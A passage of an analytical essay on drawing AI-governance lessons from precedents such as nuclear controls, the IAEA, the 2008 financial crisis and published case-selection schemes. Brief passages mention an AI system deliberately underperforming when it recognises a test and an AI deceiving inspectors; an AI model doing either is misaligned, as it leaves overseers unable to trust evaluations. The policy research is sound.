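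The failure is *overshoot*, in which rules prevent more good than harm. Anyone who expects strict rules to make people safer assumes that whatever people use instead will be no more dangerous.

How much regulation added to the cost of a reactor depends on the baseline. AI Impacts explains that the cost of a technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After four doublings it would cost about $410 million. If new rules instead raise the cost by half and stop further construction, a reactor costs $1.5 billion. That is 1.5 times the original cost, but 3.7 times what it might have been after four doublings. The larger figure is valid only if costs would have kept falling.

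Regulation plays a smaller part in other explanations. Interest rates were high in the 1970s, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than power companies had expected. American companies also built many different designs, so they learned less from each plant. They began canceling reactors well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania.

AI Impacts points to the difference between the United States and France, which had different safety rules and took reactor construction much further. But France also had a single state-owned company that built long series of similar reactors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. French construction costs also rose, though much less than American ones.

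These causes can also reinforce each other. If a rule change delays a plant by three years, a debt grows by about 12 per cent at 4 per cent interest, but by about 40 per cent at 12 per cent interest. It would be a mistake to blame the whole increase on either the rules or the interest rate.

Nuclear power is a weak counter-example if regulation explains only a small part of the cost. Even if regulation explains most of it, the rules may have been worth having, because they may have prevented serious accidents. The AI Impacts post calls public support for the present rules "gravely mistaken", and its author has the impression that most scientists reject the model the American regulator uses to estimate harm from radiation. He offers both as opinions, and a judgment of the rules would still need an estimate of the accidents they prevented.

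Whatever the size of the effect in this case, strict safety rules protect people without unacceptable drawbacks only if regulators consider the harm done by the alternatives and relax rules that prove stricter than necessary. American authorities met the second condition with the gene-splicing rules, which they began to loosen within a few years as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

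### Collecting failures

People who compile counter-examples often search for failures, so their lists are selected by outcome just as much as lists of successes are. Adding the 2008 financial crisis to such a list would make it longer but wouldn't show how often governance fails.

How a failure is found affects what we can infer from it about the failure rate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 10 per cent or 20 per cent of measures to control technologies fail. If she picks one at random and it failed, she should now think the 20 per cent rate twice as likely as the 10 per cent rate, because a random pick is twice as likely to be a failure at the higher rate. But a critic who reads through the records until he finds a failure would find one at either rate, so his example shouldn't change her view of the rate. It can still refute the claim that such measures always work, or reveal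 a hidden assumption, because both depend only on what happened in the case.

People also misuse counter-examples by rejecting a proposal simply because it has a known failure mode. Every policy can go wrong, including doing nothing. A treaty that one member violates may still leave the world with fewer weapons than no treaty would, and a control that determined buyers evade may still slow everyone else. Whether a failure mode is a good reason to reject a proposal depends on how likely it is, how much damage it would do and whether the alternatives are better.

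Amended claims also need testing on other cases, since they were adjusted to fit the ones already known. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines would be a useful test of the claim about treaties, because it has no permanent body of inspectors and mines are easy to hide. If the amended claim is right, members that still had a strong military use for mines would often have kept them in secret. A researcher should identify those members before looking up who cheated.

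## When a lesson carries over from one technology to another

A claim about governance can hold in every past case it is tested against and still be wrong about AI, because AI may lack whatever made the claim true elsewhere. Carrying a lesson over from a source to a target, called *transfer*, therefore needs its own justification. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what justifies transfer, mostly with examples from science.

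### Resemblances and causes

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to illustrate the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1960s analysis of analogies, which takes some of its terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. If Mars is the planet being compared, the Earth is the source and Mars is the target. The known similarities, such as the orbits and the moons, form the *positive analogy*. The known differences, such as Mars's much thinner air, form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* contains the features of the Earth that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out on Mars, including life. Reid wanted to show that life is probably one of the similarities.

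Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for each case. Resemblances run horizontally between the columns, and causal relations run vertically between the features of a single case. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the shared features were causally connected to the inferred one in the source case, and if no known difference removed that connection in the target case. Reid's argument fails this standard because he had plenty of resemblances but no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life, and adding more similarities would not have helped.

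Her standard is too strict for some of science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and smell. He correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. But Franklin could propose an experiment to test his prediction. Governments can't easily try out a treaty on AI and start again if it fails, so they have more reason than he had to ask about causes first.

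In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) concluded that people understand an analogy by carrying over the *relations* between things and leaving behind the *attributes* of each thing. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. People don't object that the two differ in size, shape and substance, and learning that both are often cylindrical wouldn't improve the comparison. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

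Gentner also proposed that people favour relations that belong to a connected system when they draw an analogy. The sun is heavier and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass helps explain why the planets circle the sun rather than the reverse, so only that relation carries over to the atom. In governance, two technologies that look very different can therefore respond the same way when someone cuts off the supply of a component that both need.

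A close match between relations can still mislead, because a match strengthens an analogy only if the matching feature helped to bring about the outcome. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars was the more likely home for it.

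### A test for transfer

In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha built these points into a test. Anyone who proposes an analogy must first state explicitly how the shared features are linked to the outcome in the source, then give a reason to think the same link could hold in the target. There must also be no *critical* difference between the two, meaning one that affects something the link depends on.

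In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The company had a duty of care because a carelessly made product could foreseeably hurt people who had no chance to examine it beforehand. British courts extended this duty to engineers whose bad repair made a lift collapse, but not to the makers of a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Although a lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, the duty carried over to the lift because its passengers, like the drinker, had no chance to examine it.

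Whether a lesson from another technology carries over to AI depends on whether the causes of the original outcome are also present in AI. An analyst can check this by listing the causal steps that led to that outcome and marking each one as present, weaker or absent in the case of AI. This requires knowledge of both technologies, since nobody has found an acceptable general rule for arguing by analogy. A lesson that passes is worth taking seriously, but passing doesn't prove that the policy would work.

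### Uranium and AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the making of nuclear material with the training of AI models. Uranium ore is concentrated, and centrifuges then enrich it by raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, while highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models, some of which may be dangerously capable. Strictly, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because it processes a material, which in this case is data.

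Few states have nuclear weapons, and people hope to repeat that outcome with AI. The proposed mechanism, control over a physical input, has five links.

| Link in the mechanism | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the product takes a scarce physical input | A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips | Present, but may weaken |
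| Few suppliers exist | Each controlled item with both civilian and military uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers | Some steps in chip production have a single company | Present, and stronger |
| Outsiders can detect the input and its use | Nuclear material gives off radiation | Chips do not, though large data centres are hard to hide | Weaker |
| A measurement separates dangerous from harmless use | The level of enrichment | The amount of computation, a rough guide to what a model can do | Weaker |
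| Every further copy of the product needs more of the input | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them | Absent |

The scarcity of chips may not last. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb depends mainly on physics, but developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years, it would take about 98. Sastry and colleagues expect such progress to erode many controls on computing power, so that they mostly delay the spread of a capability. They recommend using the delay to prepare defences.

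The analogy between controlling nuclear material and controlling AI chips is weaker when it comes to theft. A trained model consists of *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, which fit in ordinary computer files. Nuclear secrets leak too, but a country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the material, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. If training took 100,000 chips and running one copy takes eight, the thief needs only eight. Chip controls could still limit the scale of the harm somewhat by stopping the thief from running a million copies at once.

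Controls on chips can therefore influence who trains the next frontier model, but they have much less effect on who obtains an existing one. That depends on how well developers guard the weights and whether they publish them. Governments developed nuclear controls over decades, largely in response to crises. They could tighten those controls after each failure because every new bomb still needed material, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

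The nuclear case also has a weakness as a precedent for export controls, because alliances and sanctions helped to limit the number of nuclear states too. If alliances mattered most, a government that copied the export controls without the promises of defence would miss the most important part.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the agency to the US Senate in May 2023 as a precedent for regulating AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops this idea into a detailed proposal for an International AI Agency. It would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies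 and states follow them, and help poorer countries benefit from the technology. It would grow in stages, from joint work by the government institutes that test AI models to inspections of data centres. A companion treaty would allow only countries that met the standards to import advanced chips.

To judge the proposal, we need to know why the IAEA works as well as it does. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared activity. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. States accept this system partly because of a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the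 nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

Critics object that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and don't agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models will produce evidence about the rest. Röhrlich's history gives him some support. She calls it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders they had to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several people involved in early nuclear policy thought nobody could stop the spread, and states took more than a decade after the war to set up the IAEA. If they did so without a firm consensus, the lack of one today is not a critical difference. Still, people in 1957 knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, and there has been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers.

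The objection that inspectors can't count software is harder to answer. Belfield grants that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes physical resources. The largest training run he thought possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. He acknowledges that his reply depends on the best models continuing to need ever more computation, and that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

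Even then, inspectors would be measuring computation, while governments mostly worry about what models can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that nothing equivalent exists for AI capabilities. It also claims that inspectors must be as capable as a system to verify what it can do. This goes too far, since a poor chess player can see who won a game. The claim is more plausible for a system that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. An AI agency might therefore be good at checking how much computation a company used but bad at certifying that the resulting model was safe.

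People also disagree about how well the IAEA has worked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a vital role model for AI and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment sites and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. But an Iranian opposition group had publicised the main enrichment site in 2002, before inspectors went there, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb in 2006. The agency can detect cheating, at least with outside help, but it can't stop a determined state because it works by consent and has no enforcement power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects an AI version to have the same limits.

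The most troublesome difference seems to be that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only countries without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, open some civilian sites voluntarily. Those two countries also lead in frontier AI, so an AI agency would have to inspect states that the nuclear system largely exempts. Belfield's incentive is also weakest for them, since the United States controls much of the chip supply and China is building its own.

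American companies already let some outsiders test their models. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) notes that British and American government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and asks why the other 191 states shouldn't have the same assurance. But a company that lets friendly governments test its models may not want an international body with staff from rival countries to test them.

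The nuclear comparison also doesn't cover a machine that itself resists inspection. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that nuclear weapons are tools, while AI systems far more capable than people would pursue their own objectives. If so, inspectors would have to worry about deception by the model as well as by its owner.

Several of these difficulties concern inspection, which makes other models attractive. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek version of an essay on slowing the AI race, the political scientist Robert Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty for now and proposes a standard-setting body like those in global finance. According to Belfield, an earlier plan by Trager and colleagues would have had an international organisation certify whole countries, leaving each government to supervise its own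 companies. That avoids sending foreign inspectors into data centres, but it relies on governments to be strict with companies they may regard as national assets. Supporters of the finance model would have to apply the same test to it and ask what makes countries follow financial standards. If countries comply because foreign banks avoid those with a bad rating, an AI version needs a similarly strong penalty, and loss of access to chips is again the obvious candidate.

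### Uses that need no close resemblance

The political scientist Sophia Hatz thinks critics of the nuclear analogy expect the wrong thing from it. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, then followed up their references. She left out works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 deal with four kinds of problem.

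| Problem area | An example of what researchers take from nuclear history |
|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | After 1945, governments briefly considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, and a shock from AI might create another such opening |
| International security | States might deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure |
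| International institutions and agreements | Inspectors could monitor chips much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material |
| Domestic safety rules | Developers could have to show that risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do |

Her method suits a survey of how researchers use the analogy, but it can't show how often the analogy misleads people. Someone who studied nuclear history and found no lessons for AI would probably have failed her second condition, so the 43 works were in effect selected for containing a lesson.

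Hatz accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ greatly and that nobody should simply copy the IAEA. Her main finding is that researchers also use nuclear history in three ways that require the two technologies to be only slightly similar. They borrow *concepts*, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea behind the threats of sabotage. They look for *warnings*. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so some researchers advise against AI agreements that would lock in one country's lead. They also find a *wider range of options*. Serious people once proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, which makes equally radical ideas for AI easier to discuss.

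*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) shows that a concept from nuclear history can be useful for AI even though the technologies differ. The IAEA checks separately whether a state's declaration is *correct* (what it lists is accurate) and whether it is *complete* (it leaves nothing out). Iraq's declaration could be correct about the sites it listed and still be incomplete because it omitted a secret programme. Similarly, a company with data centres could report one training run truthfully and conceal another. The distinction applies to any declaration, so using it for AI doesn't require showing that chips resemble uranium.

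The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates conceptual analogies from predictive ones, and a warning is predictive. Anyone who warns that an AI agreement will fail as the Baruch Plan did assumes that whatever made the plan fail is present again. If the Soviet Union refused because it was behind and expected to catch up, the warning applies to a rival in that position today. It applies less to a rival that is already level, or to one that fears the technology more than it fears falling behind. Hatz counts it as a further lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI, but that conclusion also depends on finding a critical difference between the two cases. Critics who found such differences in the proposal for an AI agency therefore produced the warning themselves. Her defence shows that their findings are useful, but it does not answer their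 objection to copying the agency.

The analogy risks becoming impossible to refute, because it counts as a success whether or not AI resembles nuclear technology. If it does, researchers gain a policy to copy, and if it doesn't, they gain a warning. This isn't a contradiction, since Hatz is defending the analogy's usefulness rather than its truth, but usefulness can be tested too. One could ask whether aviation or finance would have supplied the same ideas with less effort, and whether the nuclear comparison has crowded out those alternatives. Hatz finds that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk. The analogy may have led researchers to consider more options based on nuclear policy and fewer based on other fields.

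A borrowed concept can also be tested and found wrong if somebody states what it implies. In the nineteenth century some physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light from glowing gases for the frequency patterns that such vibrations would produce. The analogy gave them ideas and a prediction they could check, but quantum theory eventually provided a quite different explanation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction can be tested in a similar way. It can deter a state only if rivals can find out what that state is building, can damage the project badly enough to matter, and are willing to risk retaliation. Any of these conditions might turn out to be false, and a single well-hidden data centre would be evidence against the first.

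## Published criteria for choosing cases, compared

The test for transfer applies to a case that someone has already chosen. Between 2013 and 2024, four research groups tried to make the choice more systematic by listing the features a useful precedent for AI should have and judging candidate cases against them. Their results differ partly because each group asked a different question.

### Six features of a future threat

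In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know how well governments would handle artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to examine how policy-makers had handled comparable events. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of AGI that such an event should largely share:

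- the threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time
- the world has little experience of it
- a good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries
- preparing for it may take careful work in advance
- policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Climate change matched poorly. Its harms fall mainly on people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less to fear for themselves. MIRI also judged the likely losses, about 20 per cent of income a year for the poorest people, to be far smaller than those it expected from AGI. Solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, failed on the size of the harm alone. The highest estimate of their average cost was $30 billion a year. Over fifty years that comes to $1.5 trillion, about a ninth of what the 2008 financial crisis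 cost Americans. Eradicating smallpox required global cooperation, but the disease was thousands of years old and several countries had already eliminated it at home.

The 2008 financial crisis was a partial match. American lenders had given mortgages to many people who couldn't repay them. Banks bundled the loans into securities, rating agencies gave many of them top ratings, and investors bought them with borrowed money. When house prices fell, the losses spread through the whole financial system. To prevent this, many separate regulators and firms would have had to cooperate, though mostly within one country. Financial crises also happen fairly regularly, this one threatened few people's lives, and some of the key figures collected large bonuses.

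Sinick concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI. People in power had been overconfident and neglected unlikely dangers. Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that regulates futures trading, warned in 1998 about the lack of supervision of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Senior officials opposed her. Other risks fell outside every agency's responsibilities, so each agency could leave them to somebody else. Sinick thought people might do the same with AI if they believed the danger was small, but that fear for their own lives would give them a reason to act if they believed it was large.

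His investigation was shallow, as MIRI acknowledges, and relied on one book by the economist Alan Blinder. It also started from a known failure, and left out financial crises that officials prevented and warnings that, unlike Born's, turned out to be wrong. The sixth feature adds a disputed assumption about how much damage AGI would do. MIRI rejected solar storms, and partly rejected climate change, because their damage looked small compared with a catastrophe from AGI. Someone who expects less damage from AGI could apply the same six features and keep both cases.

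Chatham House, a London policy institute, also chose the financial crisis as a source of lessons for AI governance, but as an example of an interventionist response, in which governments rescued banks and later tightened the rules. The two choices are compatible because the failure to prevent the crash and the reaction to it are separate episodes. A list entry that reads only "the 2008 financial crisis" is therefore ambiguous.

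### Thirty minutes per case

For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts asked the narrower question of whether anyone had prepared for a complex danger decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working. Researchers gathered 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each lead, scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and combined the scores into a weighted average.

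| What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|
| People acted many years before the threat was due | 20 |
| They had little feedback while working on a solution | 10 |
| The solution depended on a complex prediction | 5 |
| The threat was new | 3 |
| The threat was severe | 2 |
| Few other scientists were concerned | 2 |
| The solution was useful only against this threat | 2 |
| Total | 44 |

Korzekwa's benchmark was the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret before anyone had built an atomic bomb. It scored 7.24, higher than any of the new cases. Antibiotic resistance came closest at 7.11, because of a warning that Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, gave in his 1945 Nobel lecture. A high score doesn't mean that the effort succeeded. Hatz reports that Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts in depth and found their success limited or ambiguous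 at best.

The geochemist Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol, which is on Thierry's list of technologies that societies gave up, scored only 3.74 because the harm had already begun. The campaign can still be a good example of restraint, which is different from foresight. Severity counts for only 2 of the 44 points, so preparations for solar storms, which MIRI had ruled out because the threat was too small, could score 6.74 and be among the promising cases.

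The order of the leading cases means little. Korzekwa gave a range for each score, and the top of the range was on average 80 per cent higher than the bottom. A range that wide centred on 7.11 would run from about 5.1 to 9.1, so the 0.13 gap between Fleming and Szilárd is negligible.

Fleming's high score also seems to rest on a mistake. AI Impacts says he spoke more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria. In fact, doctors had reported resistant staphylococci by 1942, although resistant pneumonia bacteria did not appear until the 1960s. The survey used a formula that gives 9.6 points for acting 20 years ahead and 2.75 for acting no years ahead. If Korzekwa credited Fleming with 20 years and the right number was zero, the correction is

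(9.6 − 2.75) × 20 / 44 = 3.1 points.

Antibiotic resistance would drop from 7.11 to about 4.0, slightly below Hurricane Katrina. Half an hour per case is enough to decide what to read next, which was the survey's purpose, but too little to catch an error like this.

### How weights decide a ranking

The error matters so much because the "years in advance" criterion carries 20 of the 44 points, or 45 per cent. That weight can also reverse the order of two cases even when every score is correct. Suppose case A scores 9 on years in advance and 4 on each of the other six criteria, while case B scores 3 on years in advance and 7 on each of the others.

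| | Years in advance | Each of the other six | Weighted average | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 9 | 4 | (20 × 9 + 24 × 4) / 44 = 6.27 | (9 + 6 × 4) / 7 = 4.71 |
| Case B | 3 | 7 | (20 × 3 + 24 × 7) / 44 = 5.18 | (3 + 6 × 7) / 7 = 6.43 |

Case A overtakes case B when the weights are applied. If the "years in advance" criterion carries a share *w* of the total weight, A scores 4 + 5*w* and B scores 7 − 4*w*, so A leads whenever *w* is more than one third. A heavy weight on early action suits a survey of foresight, but AI Impacts doesn't explain why early action should count ten times as much as severity. A researcher studying how governments respond to severe risks could reasonably reverse those two weights.

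The weights also affected one of the survey's general findings. AI Impacts reports that past efforts fell furthest short on feedback and years in advance, each of which lowered the total by an average of 1.35 points. But it adds in a note that without the weights, the cases did best on years in advance. The survey is therefore poor evidence that people usually prepare too late.

The result on feedback is more reliable. No case scored above 7, because even people who seemed to have no feedback could usually learn something as they went along. Switzerland, for example, planned its mountain defences while watching how other countries' wars went. AI Impacts suggests that either people preparing for advanced AI will get more feedback than they expect or AI really is unusual, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

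### Matching technologies to kinds of AI

In a study for RAND that used no scores, Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people already wanted to copy parts of their governance, and also because the four differ from one another. He then compared them on four features. The last column below applies the same features to dangerous AI that anyone can build on ordinary computers.

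| | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Dangerous AI that anyone can build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing | No | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Vermeer allows for several kinds of AI, whereas MIRI described one future AGI and looked for events that resembled it. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks nuclear governance may be a useful model. If the risks are minimal, he suggests the internet, where governments left most decisions to technical communities. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he suggests genetic engineering, where scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules.

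The third match doesn't follow from the features. AI that anyone can build on ordinary computers shares all four of encryption's values but only two of genetic engineering's. Vermeer prefers genetic engineering because its early rules are widely seen as a success, whereas the export controls on encryption broke down. It makes sense to avoid the encryption model because it failed in similar conditions, but the genetic engineering model succeeded in different ones. As Vermeer notes, genetic engineers nearly always work with physical things such as cell cultures or patients, and strict laws already cover that work. A government couldn't rely on similar physical materials or existing laws to regulate AI that people could build at home.

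He also chose only features found in at least one of the four cases, which excluded any that mattered only in aviation or medicine. The features are also coarse. Vermeer notes that those of his nuclear scenario could also describe self-driving cars, which nobody proposes to govern like nuclear material.

### A search of federal agencies

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected that researchers had mostly chosen their case studies by intuition. They limited their own search to US federal agencies with available data and looked for those with extreme values on several variables, of which they kept five. The table compares the two agencies that ranked highest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Federal Reserve.

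| Variable | Measure | EPA | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's rules | 4,823,377 | 400,042 |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| Enforcement | Fines on very large companies since 2000; this row counts those above $30 million | 52 | 18 |
| Risk assessment | Terms such as "risk analysis" in the rules | 409 | 1,165 |
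| Uncertainty | Terms such as "scenario analysis" in the rules | 94 | 11 |

The researchers rescaled each variable so that the lowest agency scored 0 and the highest scored 1, then averaged the results. The EPA scored almost twice as high as the Federal Reserve. Several other financial regulators also scored well, as did the office that licenses commercial rocket launches.

The EPA stays ahead of the Federal Reserve even after large changes to any one weight. If the other four weights stay equal to each other, the published figures imply that the Federal Reserve overtakes the EPA once the weight on risk assessment rises from 20 per cent to about 47 per cent, or the weight on expertise from 20 to about 72. But the measures favour agencies with long rule books. For every million words such as "shall" and "must", the EPA's rules contain about 19 uncertainty terms and 85 risk terms, while the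 rocket-launch office's contain about 210 and 4,220. Dividing by length is only a rough correction, but it would also put the EPA behind the Federal Reserve on both variables.

Counting words also produced some odd results. The highest-scoring regulations included rules on growing hemp and on sounding train horns at level crossings, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues call "amusingly irrelevant" to AI. The Food and Drug Administration scored zero on uncertainty, although two of the five experts they interviewed said it handles uncertainty well. The agency also tends to punish companies by stopping their sales, which a count of fines misses. The researchers offer the results as suggestions for further study, and readers can easily discard the irrelevant ones.

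The high scores of financial regulators are harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve and several others already oversaw parts of the financial system before 2008, and Blinder partly blames the crisis on how poorly regulators did their jobs. After the crash, regulators rewrote their highest-scoring rules, which set how much capital a bank must hold. A high score therefore describes the rules as of 2024 and doesn't show that the agency has protected anyone. A researcher could still learn a lot by comparing the same agency before and after 2008.

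Intuition also shaped the search indirectly, because the researchers took their variables from earlier case studies, some of them their own, that had been chosen by intuition. A study of only the top scorers would also lack a comparison group of agencies without expertise or strict rules.

### The variable that failed

Anderson-Samways and colleagues had also planned to measure attention to tail risks, unlikely events with very serious consequences. They drew up 20 main search terms, including "black swan", "fat tail" and "catastrophic risk", and asked two experts which ones captured the idea. The experts agreed on 46 per cent of the terms, no better than chance, so the researchers discarded the results.

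Their interviews were also inconclusive. Two of the five experts said that no federal agency explicitly tries to deal with tail risks, while two others named the EPA. The choice of terms may be part of the problem. The Federal Reserve requires large banks to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, but "stress test" was not among the main terms.

The gap matters for advanced AI because the worst outcomes people fear from it are tail risks, or at least have never happened. Regulating them differs from regulating ordinary pollution. Suppose one factory's fumes kill ten people every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 10,000. On average, both kill ten people a year. After ten years, the first factory's regulator has about a hundred deaths to learn from. There is a 99 per cent chance that the second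 factory has not exploded, in which case its regulator may face pressure to relax rules that appear to prevent nothing.

Dropping a measure that doesn't work is better than keeping it, but it has the same effect on the ranking as giving the measure a weight of zero. The EPA ranks first because it has many rules, qualified staff and a record of large fines. Some of its rules deal with infrequent or uncertain harms, such as cancer from air pollutants. But the ranking gives no reason to think the EPA is a better guide than, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for someone who wants to prevent a single enormous accident.

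### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

More recent authors have mostly given up scoring and compare something narrower than a whole technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, looks for a precedent for each article separately. It says that earlier agreements show that similar mechanisms are feasible but don't guarantee that they would work for AI, and it argues for their effectiveness on other grounds. This approach avoids having to decide what AI as a whole is like, but it leaves open whether states would accept as a package the mechanisms they have accepted one at a time.

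*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares how companies and governments have dealt with each other over the internet, consumer products and energy. It describes how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding on policy, but adds that AI companies need not have the same motives. Tobacco companies hid evidence that threatened their sales, so their example is a reason to expect AI companies to conceal evidence only if honesty would similarly threaten their sales. Whatever AI companies' motives, the comparison still supports the more modest lesson that governments need information only companies hold.

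*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a paper on making separate AI systems and rules work together, chooses its cases mainly for variety. Its four cases, including nanotechnology standards and a European directive on geographical data, differ in period, sector and outcome. Including different outcomes avoids the mistake of studying only successes. But with four cases that also differ in period and sector, a reader can't tell which difference produced a given outcome. Vermeer's set of four technologies has the same drawback.

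Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that people who call AI a new printing press or a new electricity rarely say which property they are comparing. They propose stating three things: the activity a technology affects, the principle by which it organises that activity, and the mechanism that puts the principle into practice. For example, a library catalogue and a chatbot both help people find information, but the catalogue points to a source, while the chatbot generates an answer from statistical patterns in its training data.

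They then separate *structural* consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from *contingent* ones, which depend on people's choices. The printing press necessarily made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies. It helped split the Catholic Church only because people translated the Bible and some princes protected the reformers. This distinction helps in choosing cases because a lesson about a structural consequence should carry over to a technology with the same mechanism, whereas a lesson about a contingent one should carry over only if the institutions are also similar.

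It is hard to decide which features are structural and which result from choices. Qadri and colleagues treat the opacity of AI models as structural but admit that it may instead result from decisions not to publish training data or invest in understanding how models work. Their scheme helps identify this disagreement but does not resolve it. Rules requiring disclosure could solve much of the problem if opacity results from those decisions, but will achieve little if it is structural.

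### Which criteria recur, and whether any of them predicts

The schemes overlap less than one might expect, given that all of them are meant to find precedents for the same technology.

| Criterion | What it describes | Who uses it | Evidence that it predicts outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the possible harm | Risk | MIRI, AI Impacts, Vermeer, Chatham House | None |
| Novelty | Risk | MIRI, AI Impacts | None |
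| Uncertainty, or need for difficult predictions | Risk | MIRI, AI Impacts, Anderson-Samways and colleagues | None |
| Preparation in advance | Actors | MIRI, AI Impacts | None |
| Incentives and conduct of those involved | Actors | MIRI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | None beyond the cases themselves |
| Expertise and enforcement | Actors | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | Partial agreement with five experts' impressions |
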